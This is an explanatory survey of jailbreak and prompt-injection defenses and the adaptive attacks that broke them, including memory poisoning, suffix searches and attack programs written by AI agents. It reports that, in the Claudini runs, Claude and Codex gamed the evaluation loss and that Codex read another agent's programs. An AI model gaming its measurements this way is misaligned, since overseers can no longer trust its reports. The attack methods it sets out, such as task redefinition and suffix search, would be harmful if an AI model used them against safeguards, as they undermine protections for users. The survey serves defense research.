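StruQ and Data Sentinel each had a separate test. The attack on StruQ aimed to make the model print a fixed phrase, and it succeeded every time. Data Sentinel checks a text by instructing a model to repeat a secret key and ignore the text. If the model fails to repeat the key, the text has presumably taken control of it. The attacker had to pass this check and switch the protected model from one task to another, such as from judging a message's sentiment to deciding whether it was spam. The attack succeeded by redefining the task in ordinary language, and the model then did the attacker's task about as accurately as an undefended model would.

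Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching hardly protected Gemini even from the static attack, which succeeded 30% of the time with no defense. They looked much better against that attack on a model that already had MetaSecAlign's training, where it succeeded 1% of the time with Spotlighting and 4% with Prompt Sandwiching. But the search succeeded 99% of the time against both. Many successful injections presented the attacker's task as a step the agent had to complete before it could fulfill the user's request. Repeating the request doesn't help against this, because the harmful step appears to be part of that request.

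The detectors failed because the successful injections often looked like routine office notes, and a detector strict enough to flag them would also flag many harmless messages.

Attacks on MELON succeeded more often when the attacker knew how it worked. MELON runs the agent a second time with a neutral request to summarize the material. If the agent uses the same tools again, the instruction must have come from the material, not the user. On Llama 3.3, the search succeeded 76% of the time without information about MELON, because some of its prompts happened to work only in the first run. With MELON's paper and code, it succeeded 95% of the time using instructions that applied only to the user's real task.

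### Results on GPT-5 Mini

The defenses did somewhat better on GPT-5 Mini, a small OpenAI model. The static attack never worked on it, even with no defense, so every defense in this table would have scored perfectly on a static test. The last column gives the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed when nobody was attacking it.

| Defense | Search attack | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
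| None | 75% | 72% |
| Spotlighting | 47% | 76% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 69% | 75% |
| Protect AI | 81% | 42% |
| PIGuard | 49% | 54% |
| Prompt Guard 2 | 75% | 77% |
| Model Armor | 56% | 61% |
| MELON | 71% | 66% |

In Nasr and colleagues' own results, Spotlighting cut the attack's success rate on GPT-5 Mini by 28 percentage points without reducing the agent's usefulness. This seems to contradict their conclusion that the prompting defenses offered no improvement over an undefended model. The search varies a good deal from run to run, and they ran it only once per scenario, but chance seems unlikely to explain the whole difference. They expect that a larger budget would break GPT-5 Mini too.

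PIGuard was the most resistant filter on both models, but it reduced the share of ordinary tasks Gemini completed from 74% to 39%. Some of PIGuard's resistance may come from blocking so much.

### The contest

More than 500 people competed in an online contest with 40 challenges and $20,000 in prizes. They wrote text to plant in an agent's data, watched what the agent did, and tried again. Shorter attacks earned more points, which encouraged contestants to keep looking for new attacks. The organizers did not tell them which models had a defense.

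The contestants beat every challenge. They produced 265 successful attacks against Spotlighting, 178 against Prompt Sandwiching and 69 against MELON. The share of submissions that worked is harder to interpret. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, it was 9.3% without a defense and 23.8% with Prompt Guard 2. A filter that only blocks text can't make the same text more effective, so contestants must have submitted different attempts to the two challenges. On one version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, the share fell from 11.1% without a defense to 0.4% with MELON. That drop may reflect real protection, but different attempts could also explain it.

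The contest and the search program shared 29 scenarios. In each scenario, at least one person succeeded, while the program succeeded in 69% of the scenarios. This comparison favors the people, since hundreds could try each scenario and the program had one run. Only three contestants attempted all 29. The best succeeded in 75%, and the other two did worse than the program.

### Limits of the study

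Nasr and colleagues tested only RPO and circuit breakers against jailbreaks, and tested the other ten defenses against prompt injection. The success rates can't be used to rank the twelve defenses, because the test sets, models and attacks differed.

The researchers set no limit on the attacker's computing power because they wanted to know whether attackers could break a defense at all. They don't consider a defense secure if a few days of computation on rented hardware can break it. In practice, the search program needed few queries. In the scenarios where it succeeded, the median number of queries before the first success ranged from 13 to 110, depending on the model and defense, and the program usually stopped improving after 100 to 200.

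The study also left out one kind of defense. Systems such as CaMeL plan which tools to use before the model reads any outside material, so planted text can't change the plan. The study's attacks would have failed against these systems in most of the chosen scenarios. However, such systems suit only a limited set of tasks, because an agent often has to read a message before it can know what to do next. The study is strong evidence against the four classes of defense it tested, but it doesn't show that every possible defense fails.

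### The gap between static and adaptive results

In June 2026, He, Wang and colleagues measured how much static tests overstate a defense's strength (*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*). They ran five static and six adaptive attacks against seven of the defenses that Nasr and colleagues had broken. The table gives the success rate of the strongest attack of each kind on Qwen3-4B, a small open model.

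| Defense | Strongest static attack | Strongest adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.2% | 57.5% |
| Spotlighting | 45.7% | 52.5% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 25.5% | 27.5% |
| Prompt Guard | 31.2% | 57.5% |
| PIGuard | 5.7% | 50.0% |
| Data Sentinel | 33.6% | 50.0% |
| MELON | 6.0% | 30.0% |
| MetaSecAlign | 4.5% | 25.0% |

The average over the seven defenses rose from 21.7% to 41.8%. On a Llama 3.1 model it rose by less, 11.5 percentage points, and the average increase for the two models was 15.8 points. The greatest danger of static tests, which these averages don't show, is that they can lead developers to choose the wrong defense. A developer comparing static results would have ranked PIGuard about equal to MELON and MetaSecAlign and far ahead of Prompt Sandwiching, but under adaptive attack PIGuard was almost as weak as Spotlighting.

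Two features of the experiment distort the gap in opposite directions. The static attacks ran on 420 cases, but the adaptive attacks ran on only 40, chosen because the undefended model was already vulnerable in them. Any attack would tend to do better on those 40, which exaggerates the gap. The adaptive attackers also had limited resources, which shrinks it. The search attack modeled on Nasr and colleagues' could make 200 queries instead of 800, and several of the other attacks used small language models to write their prompts.

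This probably helps explain why attacks on MetaSecAlign succeeded 25% of the time here and 96% in the earlier study, though the protected models also differed. He and colleagues also present their own defense, which trains a model to check whether each action follows from the user's request. Their strongest attack succeeded against it 7.5% of the time on Qwen3-4B. Because their attacks were so much less successful against MetaSecAlign than those in the earlier study, this result isn't strong evidence that the new defense is robust.

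Newer models are also more vulnerable to persistent attackers than single attempts suggest. In *Adaptive Adversaries*, Jain, Hartmann and Li had language models attack agents based on frontier models in 21 scenarios. The first attempt succeeded at most 1% of the time. When the attacker had 15 rounds and could react to earlier answers, the success rate rose to between 8.3% and 19.0%, depending on the defending model. Some of the increase must come from the extra tries rather than from adaptation.

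Agents that browse the web did much worse. In *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (November 2026), Zhang, Zhong and colleagues showed agents ordinary-looking pop-ups whose buttons led to malicious sites or downloads. The attackers knew how each defense worked but not its parameters, and had up to ten rounds to revise the pop-up. They succeeded about 92% of the time on average, against 10 defense setups for agents that see only the screen and 11 for agents that also receive a list of the page's buttons and links. The malicious address did not appear on the screen, so a detector that examined only a screenshot lacked the most important evidence, however well trained it was.

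### Claudini: attack programs written by AI agents

People designed the attacks in all these studies, even when a language model wrote the individual prompts. In *Claudini* (Panfilov, Romov and colleagues, March 2026, updated in November), AI agents designed the attack programs.

The researchers gave coding agents, such as Anthropic's Claude Code, the code of more than 30 earlier attacks and a script for evaluating new ones. In each round, the agent read its notes and earlier results, wrote a new attack program, tested it and recorded what to try next. Every program got the same amount of computation, so an agent couldn't improve its results just by running a program for longer.

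In one experiment, the agents developed attacks on GPT-OSS-Safeguard, an open OpenAI model that checks whether content breaks a set of rules. The attacks add a suffix that makes the model skip its reasoning and label a harmful request as harmless. On requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, the agents' best program succeeded up to 80% of the time, compared with less than 50% for existing attacks. Panfilov and colleagues had earlier reported 40% for the agent's program and at most 10% for existing attacks. Both figures rose in the update, so it doesn't show that the agents' lead over older attacks doubled.

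A second experiment tested whether the programs would work on models that the agents had not attacked. The agents developed the programs on small, unrelated models, trying to make them produce random sequences of tokens. Because these sequences had no meaning, the agents could not rely on tricks specific to jailbreaks. The researchers then ran the finished programs on the 70-billion-parameter version of MetaSecAlign to try to make it print "Hacked" instead of following the user's instruction.

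The best programs by Claude Opus 4.6 and by Kimi K2.6, an open Chinese model, succeeded on all 50 test instructions. The best older attack reached 82% after its settings were tuned automatically. On the smaller version of MetaSecAlign, Kimi's program reached 92% and Claude's 84%. The attacks succeeded even though the test was in one respect less adaptive than Nasr and colleagues'. The programs computed a new suffix for each test instruction on MetaSecAlign itself, but nobody had adapted their design to it.

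The advantage over older attacks varied. Panfilov and colleagues measured how well each program made five models output random sequences, using a loss like GCG's, averaged per token. For each model, this table compares Claude's best program with the best older attack, tuned or not.

| Model | Used during development | Best older attack | Best of Claude's programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 (7B) | Yes | 2.24 | 0.27 |
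| Llama 2 (7B) | Yes | 3.05 | 3.97 |
| Gemma (7B) | Yes | 2.44 | 2.33 |
| Gemma 2 (2B) | No | 0.27 | 0.67 |
| Llama 3 (8B) | No | 2.01 | 0.40 |

On Llama 3, which the agent had never attacked, the loss fell from 2.01 to 0.40, which means the typical probability of each desired token rose from about 13% to about 67%. Older attacks remained better on Llama 2 and Gemma 2, but Claude's programs were ahead on average. The best of them had an average loss of 1.85, compared with 2.51 for the best older attack.

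### How much the agents owed to earlier attacks

The agents' programs depended heavily on the attacks they were given. Panfilov and colleagues found no fundamentally new algorithm among them. The agents most often merged two or more published methods, and most of the versions only changed the settings of an earlier one. Claude and Kimi, working separately, combined the same two attacks from 2024. The most original additions were ways to restart a search that had stopped making progress.

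Ordinary tuning software, with no language model, also improved several of the older attacks considerably. It cut the average loss of one, an improved version of GCG, from 3.43 to 2.51. So part of the agents' advantage over the published attacks came from tuning that the attacks' human designers could have done themselves.

In some runs, the researchers gave the agents only GCG to start from. During one of these, OpenAI's agent Codex discovered that Claude was running on the same computers. It read Claude's programs and tried to base its own on them. The researchers stopped the run and restarted it from an earlier point.

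They also had to watch for cheating on the measurements. After about 95 versions in one run, Claude ran out of real improvements. It began searching for lucky random starting points and starting each run from the previous best suffix. The reported loss fell sharply, but the resulting attacks did not work on new targets. Codex found within eight attempts that copying the desired output into the starting prompt lowered the loss without improving the attack program.

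### The cost of an adaptive test

These agents make one kind of adaptive test much cheaper. Panfilov and colleagues used ordinary subscriptions costing $200 for Claude Code, $100 for Codex and $20 for the service that ran Kimi. Each run used five A100 graphics processors. With Codex, an experiment on random sequences averaged about 19 minutes, so 100 experiments would take about 32 hours, or roughly 160 processor-hours. Testing the finished programs on large models took more computation. By comparison, the prizes alone in Nasr and colleagues' contest totaled $20,000.

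Panfilov and colleagues argue that every new defense should now have to withstand attacks of this kind before anyone considers it robust. If a defense's parameters are available, cost is no longer a good reason to skip this test. A person still has to check that the improvements are real and choose what the attack program should minimize. That choice can decide the result, as it did in the re-examination of JBShield.

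A defense that survived such a test would still not have faced some important attacks. The programs need gradients, so they can't directly attack a model that a company keeps on its own servers. The suffixes for GPT-OSS-Safeguard were mostly unreadable, so a perplexity filter might catch them. Those for MetaSecAlign contained more readable fragments, but the researchers fed them to the model as tokens, not text. Some might stop working if an attacker typed them out, because the tokenizer could split the same characters into different tokens. Nasr and colleagues' search program and contestants wrote readable injections, which don't have these limitations.

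Attackers can use the same agents. Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues argued in 2023 that a defense can be valuable mainly because it makes attacks expensive. Part of that value depended on the expert work needed to design an attack, and agents can now do some of that work for the price of a subscription and a few days of computing.

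## How long each defense lasted

The table lists eight of these defenses in order of publication, each with the earliest published attack known to have beaten it. Where only the months are certain, an interval can be off by almost a month either way.

| Defense | First public | Attack that beat it | Date of attack | Interval | Adaptive? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity filter | August 27, 2023 | AutoDAN (left to right) | October 23, 2023 | 57 days | Yes |
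| Paraphrasing | September 2023 | Request to copy the suffix (Purple Problem) | March 2024 | 6 months | Yes |
| SmoothLLM | October 2023 | PAIR | October 2023 | 1 week | No |
| RPO | January 2024 | GCG, run against the defended model | October 2025 | 21 months | Yes |
| R2D2 | February 2024 | Prompt with an example to imitate | April 2024 | 2 months | Yes |
| Circuit breakers | June 2024 | Altered input vectors | July 2024 | 1 month | Yes |
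| Prompt-Guard-86M | July 2024 | Spaces between letters | July 29, 2024 | About 1 week | Yes |
| JBShield | February 2025 | GCG with a new objective | May 2026 | 15 months | Yes |

Five of the eight defenses failed within about two months. Some of the listed intervals are too long. The genetic AutoDAN also got past perplexity filters and came out earlier in October 2023, so the filter lasted between five and eight weeks. Earlier breaks may also have gone unnoticed in papers on other topics, which would shorten the intervals further.

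The SmoothLLM entry may instead understate how long the defense lasted. PAIR appeared a week after SmoothLLM, but the current version of the PAIR paper also includes results for Gemini, which Google released that December, so the test against SmoothLLM may be a later addition too.

The dates also depend on how often an attack must succeed to count as beating a defense, and there is no agreed threshold. PAIR's prompts got past SmoothLLM on 39% of requests with Vicuna and on none with Llama 2. If the threshold is more than half of requests, SmoothLLM's break moves to 2025, when the NonTextual Target Attack reached 79% on Llama 3. JBShield would barely qualify as broken, because the attack by Derya and Sunar averaged 46.2% and exceeded 50% only in its strongest settings.

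### Three clocks

The table measures the time to the first break. If weaknesses reported by a defense's own designers also count, several defenses lasted no time at all. When Mazeika and colleagues published R2D2, they reported that GCG never succeeded against it on HarmBench's standard requests, but PAIR succeeded on 58.5% of them and TAP on 68.3%. The designers of circuit breakers limited their claim to single exchanges, and two months later human testers broke the defense mostly with conversations of several messages. Zhang and colleagues reported that their own adaptive attacks on JBShield succeeded up to 18% of the time on one model, though they had faulted earlier defenses for failing to withstand "the test of time".

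It is hard to measure exactly how long a defense lasted, because authors revise their papers. Alon and Kamfonas posted the first version of their perplexity paper on August 27, 2023, and revised versions on November 5 and 7, after both AutoDAN attacks were public. Their warning that fluent attacks would make the filter irrelevant may have been in the first version, or they may have added it once such attacks existed.

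The second measure of how long a defense lasted ends when outsiders first broke it. For most of the defenses, this is the date in the table. SmoothLLM is an exception because its designers also helped write PAIR, so their result doesn't show how long anyone else took to find the weakness.

The third measure is the time until one team attacks a whole group of defenses and adapts its attacks to each. This time is much longer. Perplexity filters and paraphrasing had a small test of this kind in March 2024, in the Purple Problem, and a larger one in March 2025, when Zhan and colleagues broke eight defenses. Circuit breakers were not tested this way until the study of twelve defenses in October 2025, 16 months after they appeared, although outsiders had first broken them within weeks. RPO's broad re-test was also the first time outsiders broke it with an adaptive attack. SmoothLLM got a broad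 re-test only in August 2026, almost three years after it appeared, and that test used existing prompts without adapting them. Neither 2025 study included R2D2 or JBShield.

Researchers compared defenses across many existing attacks sooner. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) lists one such comparison from 2024, with 9 attacks and 7 defenses, and another from 2025, with 19 attacks and 9 defenses. In the larger one, no defense was best against every attack. Such comparisons show which attack families a defense misses, but running more attacks doesn't make any of them adaptive.

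A developer choosing a defense could often have seen signs of its weak spot in the designers' own tables on the day it was published. The first successful attack confirmed that someone could exploit the weakness, usually on one or two models. Only the broad re-tests put several defenses through comparable tests, and by then the defenses were more than a year old.

### Why a long interval may mean little

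RPO lasted 21 months, the longest of any defense in the table, but GCG, the attack that broke it, had already been public for six months when RPO appeared. The attackers of October 2025 only had to run GCG against the defended model.

*Defensive Prompt Patch* (Xiong, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tested RPO against six existing attacks on Llama 2 and compared it with the paper's own defense, which also adds text to the prompt.

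| Attack | No defense | RPO |
|---|---|---|
| Base64 | 99% | 0% |
| Examples of harmful answers | 69% | 42% |
| Genetic AutoDAN | 64% | 28% |
| GCG | 55% | 19% |
| TAP | 12% | 6% |
| PAIR | 10% | 6% |

In tests by Xiong and colleagues, RPO cut the average success rate from 51.5% to 16.8%, well short of the 0% on Llama 2 that *Robust Prompt Optimization for Defending Language Models Against Jailbreaking Attacks* reports for the JailbreakBench tests. Xiong and colleagues had a reason to prefer their own defense, and the two papers used different requests, so their figures don't refute RPO's. But they do show that outsiders had evidence of RPO's weakness in 2024. No outside attack adapted to RPO seems to have been published until October 2025. Someone may have tried one earlier, failed and not published, since researchers rarely write papers about attacks that don't work.

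JBShield lasted 15 months, which is slightly better evidence of strength because Derya and Sunar had to try several search objectives before one worked well. But they built on earlier research into refusal, and they cite other researchers who had already bypassed similar detectors. Much of the delay may again have been time when nobody was working on the problem.

Short intervals can also mislead. SmoothLLM's designers must have developed PAIR at largely the same time. Handwritten jailbreaks that pass a perplexity filter had circulated for months before anyone proposed the filter. In such cases the interval reflects when people published and is a poor guide to how much effort the attack took.

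A later break also doesn't show that the original results were wrong. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) tests several older defenses with a search for fluent prompts that targets whatever quantity each defense computes. Some of the designers had originally tested their defenses against GCG-style searches with no limit on gibberish. The paper describes its findings as the result of a harder test, "not a correction of the original papers". That seems fair for a defense presented as a gibberish filter, but less fair for one like RPO, whose designers called it resistant to adaptive attacks.

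Most of the tests behind the table also used small open models, such as Vicuna, Llama 2 and the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3. Attackers could often see the model's parameters, and nobody suspended their accounts for repeated failed attempts. A company can combine defenses and change them without notice, as OpenAI apparently did with GPT-3.5 in 2023. A defense that failed in a week on Vicuna might therefore last longer in a commercial product. It might also fail sooner, because a popular product attracts more attackers than a research paper. Prompt-Guard-86M is the exception in the table, since Meta released it for developers to use. Meta later fixed the weakness, so that attack also worked only for a limited time.

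### The defenses that are missing

The table includes only defenses that somebody broke, which makes failure look more certain than it is. Derya and Sunar's survey of earlier work describes others, including SafeDecoding and RAIN, which intervene while the model writes its answer, and GradSafe and Gradient Cuff, which check the model's gradients for signs of an attack. They criticize the design of all four, arguing for example that SafeDecoding and RAIN rely on safety signals that jailbreaks suppress, but they don't cite an attack that broke any of them. These defenses may be strong, or researchers may have had no particular reason to attack them.

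Correcting for this would require knowing how many published jailbreak defenses have faced an adaptive attack and how many survived. Nobody appears to have published such a count. *A Critical Evaluation of Defenses against Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025) lists four defenses whose papers left out adaptive attacks, but it gives no total, and all four target prompt injection. The two broad studies of 2025 attacked eight and twelve defenses. Adding these numbers would count some techniques twice, and only two of the twelve, RPO and circuit breakers, were tested against jailbreaks.

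In the larger study, the attacks succeeded 71% of the time against PIGuard and 89% against MELON, both of which guard against prompt injection rather than jailbreaks. Munirathinam's secondhand account misstates this, describing the study as extending the result to jailbreak defenses, with success rates above 90% against twelve of them.

*How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* reports one defense that its researchers could not test with an adaptive attack because the attack would have exceeded their budget.

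### Old defenses as test baselines

Researchers have kept using several of these defenses long after attacks first broke them. A paper that introduces an attack usually tests it against a few standard defenses, known as baselines, and the oldest are easy to run and familiar to reviewers.

*MemPoison* (Wang, Chen and Yang, November 2026) describes an attack on agents that keep a long-term memory of past conversations. The attacker mentions a false statement together with an unusual trigger phrase, and the agent stores both. When a later question contains the trigger, the agent retrieves the false statement and acts on it. Without a defense, the attack succeeded up to 95% of the time.

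Wang and colleagues tested two defenses from 2023, a perplexity filter and paraphrasing. The filter used GPT-2 to score each entry before the agent stored it. In the paraphrasing defense, a language model reworded both the entries and the user's questions. The table gives attack success rates, with a range where results differed among the four paraphrasing models.

| Attack | Filter at perplexity 75 | Filter at perplexity 200 | Paraphrasing |
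|---|---|---|---|
| AgentPoison | 0% | 39% | 0% |
| MINJA | 4% | 36% | 27–30% |
| MemPoison's trigger, simply attached | 0% | 59% | 0–4% |
| MemPoison | 40% | 88% | 77–89% |

The old defenses are still useful for comparing attacks. Paraphrasing completely stopped AgentPoison but did little to stop MemPoison. The third row helps explain why. MemPoison makes its trigger look like the name of a person, place or organization, because language models tend to copy names unchanged when they reword a text. It also joins the trigger to the false statement in one coherent sentence. Without that sentence, the same trigger rarely survived paraphrasing.

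The strictest filter more than halved MemPoison's success, but it also discarded useful memories. The agent answered 71% of ordinary questions correctly with this filter and 86% with the loosest one.

An attack that beats these two defenses doesn't depend on gibberish or exact wording, but it may still fail against a defense from 2025 or 2026. The paraphrasing test is even weaker evidence here, because the agents' memory systems already reword what they store and Wang and colleagues designed the attack to survive that. They conclude that defenses should control what enters an agent's memory and check retrieved entries against trusted information, but they did not test such a defense.

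Their trial on Hermes, a popular open-source agent, suggests that the choice of model might matter. In Hermes, the chatbot itself decided what to remember. The attack succeeded every time with three of the seven models tested and 71% of the time with GPT-5.4, but only 12% of the time with Claude Opus 4.6, which usually declined to store the false statement. The choice of model made more difference than either of the 2023 defenses did in the earlier tests.

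RPO also stayed in use as a test after it was broken. In March 2026, five months after the study that broke it, *TAO-Attack* (2026) used it as one of two "advanced" defenses. The new attack succeeded against RPO 92% of the time, but an earlier improved version of GCG already reached 86%. The difference in speed is more informative, since the new attack needed an average of 71 search steps and the earlier one 133. Beating RPO was no longer a new result, so the test served to compare how quickly the two attacks did it.

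How well an old defense performs also depends on how the researchers set it up. *Someone Hid It* (2026) tests documents altered to mislead a search tool, and reports that perplexity detection is not effective against them. The attack raised the documents' perplexity, but most would have survived a filter that removed the 100 most improbable documents from a collection of about 50,000, or 0.2%. Google's tests on Gemini let the filter flag 1%, and a threshold that strict might have caught more of the altered documents.

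*Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* also finds perplexity filtering inadequate as a primary defense. Its attackers repeated the malicious text within a document, which lowered the perplexity to 14.4, below the average for clean documents. AmpleGCG had used the same trick in 2024. A windowed filter would have been a harder test.

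## What separates a patch from a method, and what a patch is worth

How long a defense lasted is a poor guide to its quality. RPO, for instance, lasted 21 months, apparently because no outsider seriously tried to break it. Whether a defense is a patch or a method is a better guide. A patch stops known attacks but fails once attackers change a feature that their attacks don't need. A method is meant to hold against new attacks and against attackers who know how it works.

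### Exploits and vulnerabilities

Computer security has a similar distinction, which *Extracting Training Data from ChatGPT* applied to language models in November 2023. The attack it described was a prompt telling ChatGPT to repeat one word forever. Eventually the model stopped repeating and produced other text, some of it copied from its training data, including a real person's or company's email address and phone number. Extracting several megabytes of training data cost about $200. In the most effective version of the attack, more than 5% of the output was 50-token passages copied word for word. OpenAI had probably trained ChatGPT not to do this, so the attack fits the definition of a jailbreak.

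A vulnerability is a flaw that someone could attack, and an exploit is an attack that uses it. A website has a vulnerability if it builds database commands by pasting in whatever visitors type. A visitor who types a command to delete a table exploits it. A firewall that rejects every request containing "drop table" stops this exploit, but other commands can do the same damage. In the ChatGPT attack, the exploit was asking the model to repeat a word. The vulnerabilities were that the model had memorized training text and that an odd prompt could make it abandon its trained behavior. A filter that looks for repeated words would leave both vulnerabilities in place.

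The researchers told OpenAI about the attack on August 30, about 90 days before they published it. SecurityWeek reported that the attack no longer worked, but The Decoder's *Research team exploits ChatGPT vulnerability to extract training data* reported mixed results. GPT-4 blocked the attack, and a version of GPT-3.5 on OpenAI's service repeated the word endlessly without leaking anything. On Microsoft's cloud, GPT-3.5 still began producing random text, though the reporter couldn't confirm that it came from the training data. A patch may therefore protect one service but not another that runs the same model.

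Programmers can repair the website by sending visitors' text to the database separately from the commands, but nobody knows an equivalent repair for jailbreaks. *Position* (2025), an essay on research into attacks on language models, argues that the problem is hard even to define, because a general-purpose model has no single task to secure. If only a complete repair counted as a method, every jailbreak defense so far would be a patch, so narrower questions are more useful for telling defenses apart.

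### Four questions about a defense

*Does the defense rely on something the attack needs, or on a by-product?* One way to find out is to remove that feature from the attack and measure how much less often it works. On Vicuna without a filter, AutoDAN's readable suffixes worked nearly as often as GCG's gibberish ones, so the gibberish was mostly a by-product of how GCG searches.

A designer can ask this question before anyone attacks the defense, but the answer depends on which attacks people know about. Until AutoDAN appeared, Jain and colleagues had good reason to think that optimized suffixes had to be gibberish.

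Some recent defenses assume that jailbreak prompts are fragile, though attackers have already found ones that aren't. Lin, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Re-Triggering Safeguards within LLMs for Jailbreak Detection*, argue that jailbreak prompts are "inherently fragile". Their defense disturbs the vectors that represent a prompt so that the model's own safeguards react to it. GCG's suffixes were fragile, but many of PAIR's role-play prompts kept working after random changes, as did most suffixes from the NonTextual Target Attack. Disturbing the vectors might still disrupt these attacks better than typos do, so the assumption is a reason for caution and not proof that the defense fails.

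The most direct test of a defense is whether it survives an attacker who knows how it works, though this test usually takes the most work. A successful attack shows that the defense is broken, but a failed one may only mean that the attacker wasn't good enough. Nasr and colleagues write that the most an evaluation can do is "fail to prove that the defense is broken". They advise academic researchers to spend some time attacking their own defenses by hand, since designers are often in the best position to find the weaknesses.

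One way to tell a patch from a method is to test the defense on attack families it was not built on. Researchers can do this easily with existing prompts, and many patches fail immediately. Alon and Kamfonas's classifier, for example, missed every human-written jailbreak. Passing proves less, because the test uses only static attacks. Circuit breakers did well in such tests, but people still broke them in longer conversations.

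Defenses differ in whether their designers say which attacks they cover. Erase-and-check's certificate covers only added text up to a stated length, so a developer knows what remains unprotected. Meta described Prompt Guard 2 as a universal jailbreak detector, which gave developers no such warning. An accurate, narrow claim doesn't make a defense stronger, but it makes the defense much harder to misuse.

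### Filtering prompts and filtering answers

Li and Liu (2025) compared a filter that checks prompts with one that checks answers in *Logit-Gap Steering*, which also introduced a fast new way of finding suffixes. They are not the Li and Liu who built InjecGuard.

Before a language model computes the probability of each possible next token, it gives every token a raw score, called a logit. Li and Liu look at the first token of the model's answer to a harmful request and compute

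gap = highest score of any refusal token − highest score of any agreeing token

If the gap is positive, the model is more likely to begin with a refusal than with agreement. Safety training widened the gap on at least 97.5% of the harmful requests in AdvBench for each of three small models. In the Llama model, for example, the median gap rose from 0.8 to 12.7. A suffix can succeed when its tokens together close the gap:

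reduction from token 1 + reduction from token 2 + … ≥ initial gap

GCG considers the whole vocabulary, but this search considers only the 30 to 99 tokens that are likely to follow the request, according to the model's probabilities. Most of the resulting suffixes read like polite phrases from a chatbot. The search produces eight suffixes in about two minutes on one graphics processor, while GCG takes more than five hours to find one universal suffix. GCG needs about 125 times as much computation as this search, and a newer, faster version that also produced eight suffixes needs about 17 times as much.

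Li and Liu tested three sets of eight suffixes, each ending with a phrase of agreement, on 13 open models, using the 520 requests in AdvBench. They counted a request as broken if any of the eight suffixes produced an answer that complied and stayed on topic. The perplexity filter rejected prompts scoring above 1,000, one of the thresholds Alon and Kamfonas tried. In a separate test, Llama Guard 3 screened the models' answers.

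| Suffixes | No defense | Perplexity filter on prompts | Llama Guard 3 on answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random characters | 54.4% | 52.7% | 6.1% |
| GCG | 64.7% | 1.0% | 8.5% |
| Logit-gap steering | 76.9% | 76.0% | 17.5% |

The perplexity filter stopped nearly all the GCG attacks and hardly any of the others. It even missed most of the random characters, whose average perplexity of 871 was just under the threshold. Llama Guard 3 blocked between 52% and 56% of answers regardless of the kind of suffix used. Li and Liu explain that it responds to the harmful content of an answer, not the style of the prompt. An attacker can freely change the prompt's style but still wants a harmful answer.

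The averages make Llama Guard 3 look more dependable than it was. On the largest Qwen model, with 72 billion parameters, it lowered the new attack's success rate only from 37.9% to 30.4%. Across all 13 models, 23% of the new attack's successes got past Llama Guard 3, compared with 13% for GCG and 11% for random characters. Li and Liu attribute this lead to the variety of their eight suffixes, which tend to fail on different requests and so leave more chances for a harmful answer to get through.

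They conclude that developers need to layer Llama Guard 3 and the perplexity filter. Their results support this for GCG, whose success rate fell from 8.5% with Llama Guard 3 alone to at most 1.0% with both. Adding the filter changed the success rate of their own suffixes by less than one percentage point.

Output filters can be attacked too. Nobody in this experiment tried to evade Llama Guard 3, so the result shows that it works across several styles of suffix, not that it withstands an attacker who knows it is there. As Kim and colleagues noted, an attacker can ask for an encoded answer that the filter can't read. Nasr and colleagues point out that safety classifiers are machine learning models, which carefully chosen text can mislead. In *STACK*, McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues attacked whole pipelines of safeguards like those AI companies use to guard their best models. Still, to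 fool an output filter, an attacker has to make the chatbot write the misleading text, which is harder than typing it into a prompt.

Li and Liu also tested whether training on some of their suffixes would protect a model against others. They trained two models on four suffixes, then tested them against four others they had built differently. They also reran the search on the trained models.

| Size of model | Success of the four unseen suffixes | Success of a new search |
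|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion parameters | 63.8% | 56.2% |
| 7 billion parameters | 1.5% | 0% |

The training was a patch on the small model and apparently something better on the larger one, which still refused only 1.7% of harmless requests. But all the suffixes came from the same research project and worked by closing the same gap. Li and Liu acknowledge that one training setup can't establish general robustness. Testing the larger model with role-play prompts or long conversations would show whether it had learned to resist more than this family of suffixes.

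### The questions applied to three defenses

| Question | Perplexity filter | Circuit breakers | Llama Guard 3 on answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does it rely on something the attack needs? | No. Gibberish is a by-product of GCG's search. | Yes, if harmful answers always produce similar representations. | Yes, if the filter can read the answer. |
| Does it survive an attacker who knows it? | No. AutoDAN's success rate stayed at 88%. | No. Nasr and colleagues succeeded every time. | Li and Liu did not test this. |
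| Does it stop families it was not built on? | No. It misses fluent prompts. | Partly. It stopped most automated attacks, but people broke it on 51.7% of requests. | Partly. It worked against three styles of suffix, but poorly on one large model. |
| Does its claim name the attacks it covers? | Yes, in Alon and Kamfonas's version. | Only partly. Its designers called it "attack-agnostic" but limited the claim to single exchanges. | It names kinds of harmful content instead of attacks. |

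The perplexity filter is the clearest patch of the three, though its designers gave the best account of their defense's limits. Circuit breakers target the harmful answer the attacker needs, but that is not enough, because the defense still has to recognize that answer in every form it might take. Kim and colleagues' distinction between defining unsafe output and enforcing the definition explains why this is difficult.

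Erase-and-check falls between a patch and a method. Its guarantee holds against an attacker who knows the whole design, as a method's should, but covers only one family of attacks. This may be the strongest guarantee a defense can currently offer, but it is far from enough to protect a chatbot.

The question about an informed attacker should count the most of the four, because it comes closest to testing what a determined attacker would do. The other three mainly help predict the result of that test before anyone runs it.

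### The case for attack-specific defenses

Jain and colleagues argued in 2023 that this standard is too strict. Image researchers had judged a defense by whether it withstood an attacker who knew everything about it but could change the image only slightly. That limit made sense when the altered image had to look normal to a person. Nobody inspects prompts this way, and an attacker can make a prompt as long as the model accepts.

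Jain and colleagues therefore proposed limiting the attacker's computation instead, and allowed 513,000 model evaluations in their own experiments. By this standard, a defense that greatly increases the number of evaluations an attack needs is valuable even if an attacker with more computation could eventually break it. They cited a defense for image classifiers that nobody had yet broken, although other researchers suspected that it was insecure and that attacking it simply took too much computation. They also defended keeping a model's parameters secret. Apple's Face ID and YouTube's Content ID, which recognizes copyrighted material, owe much of their security to this secrecy.

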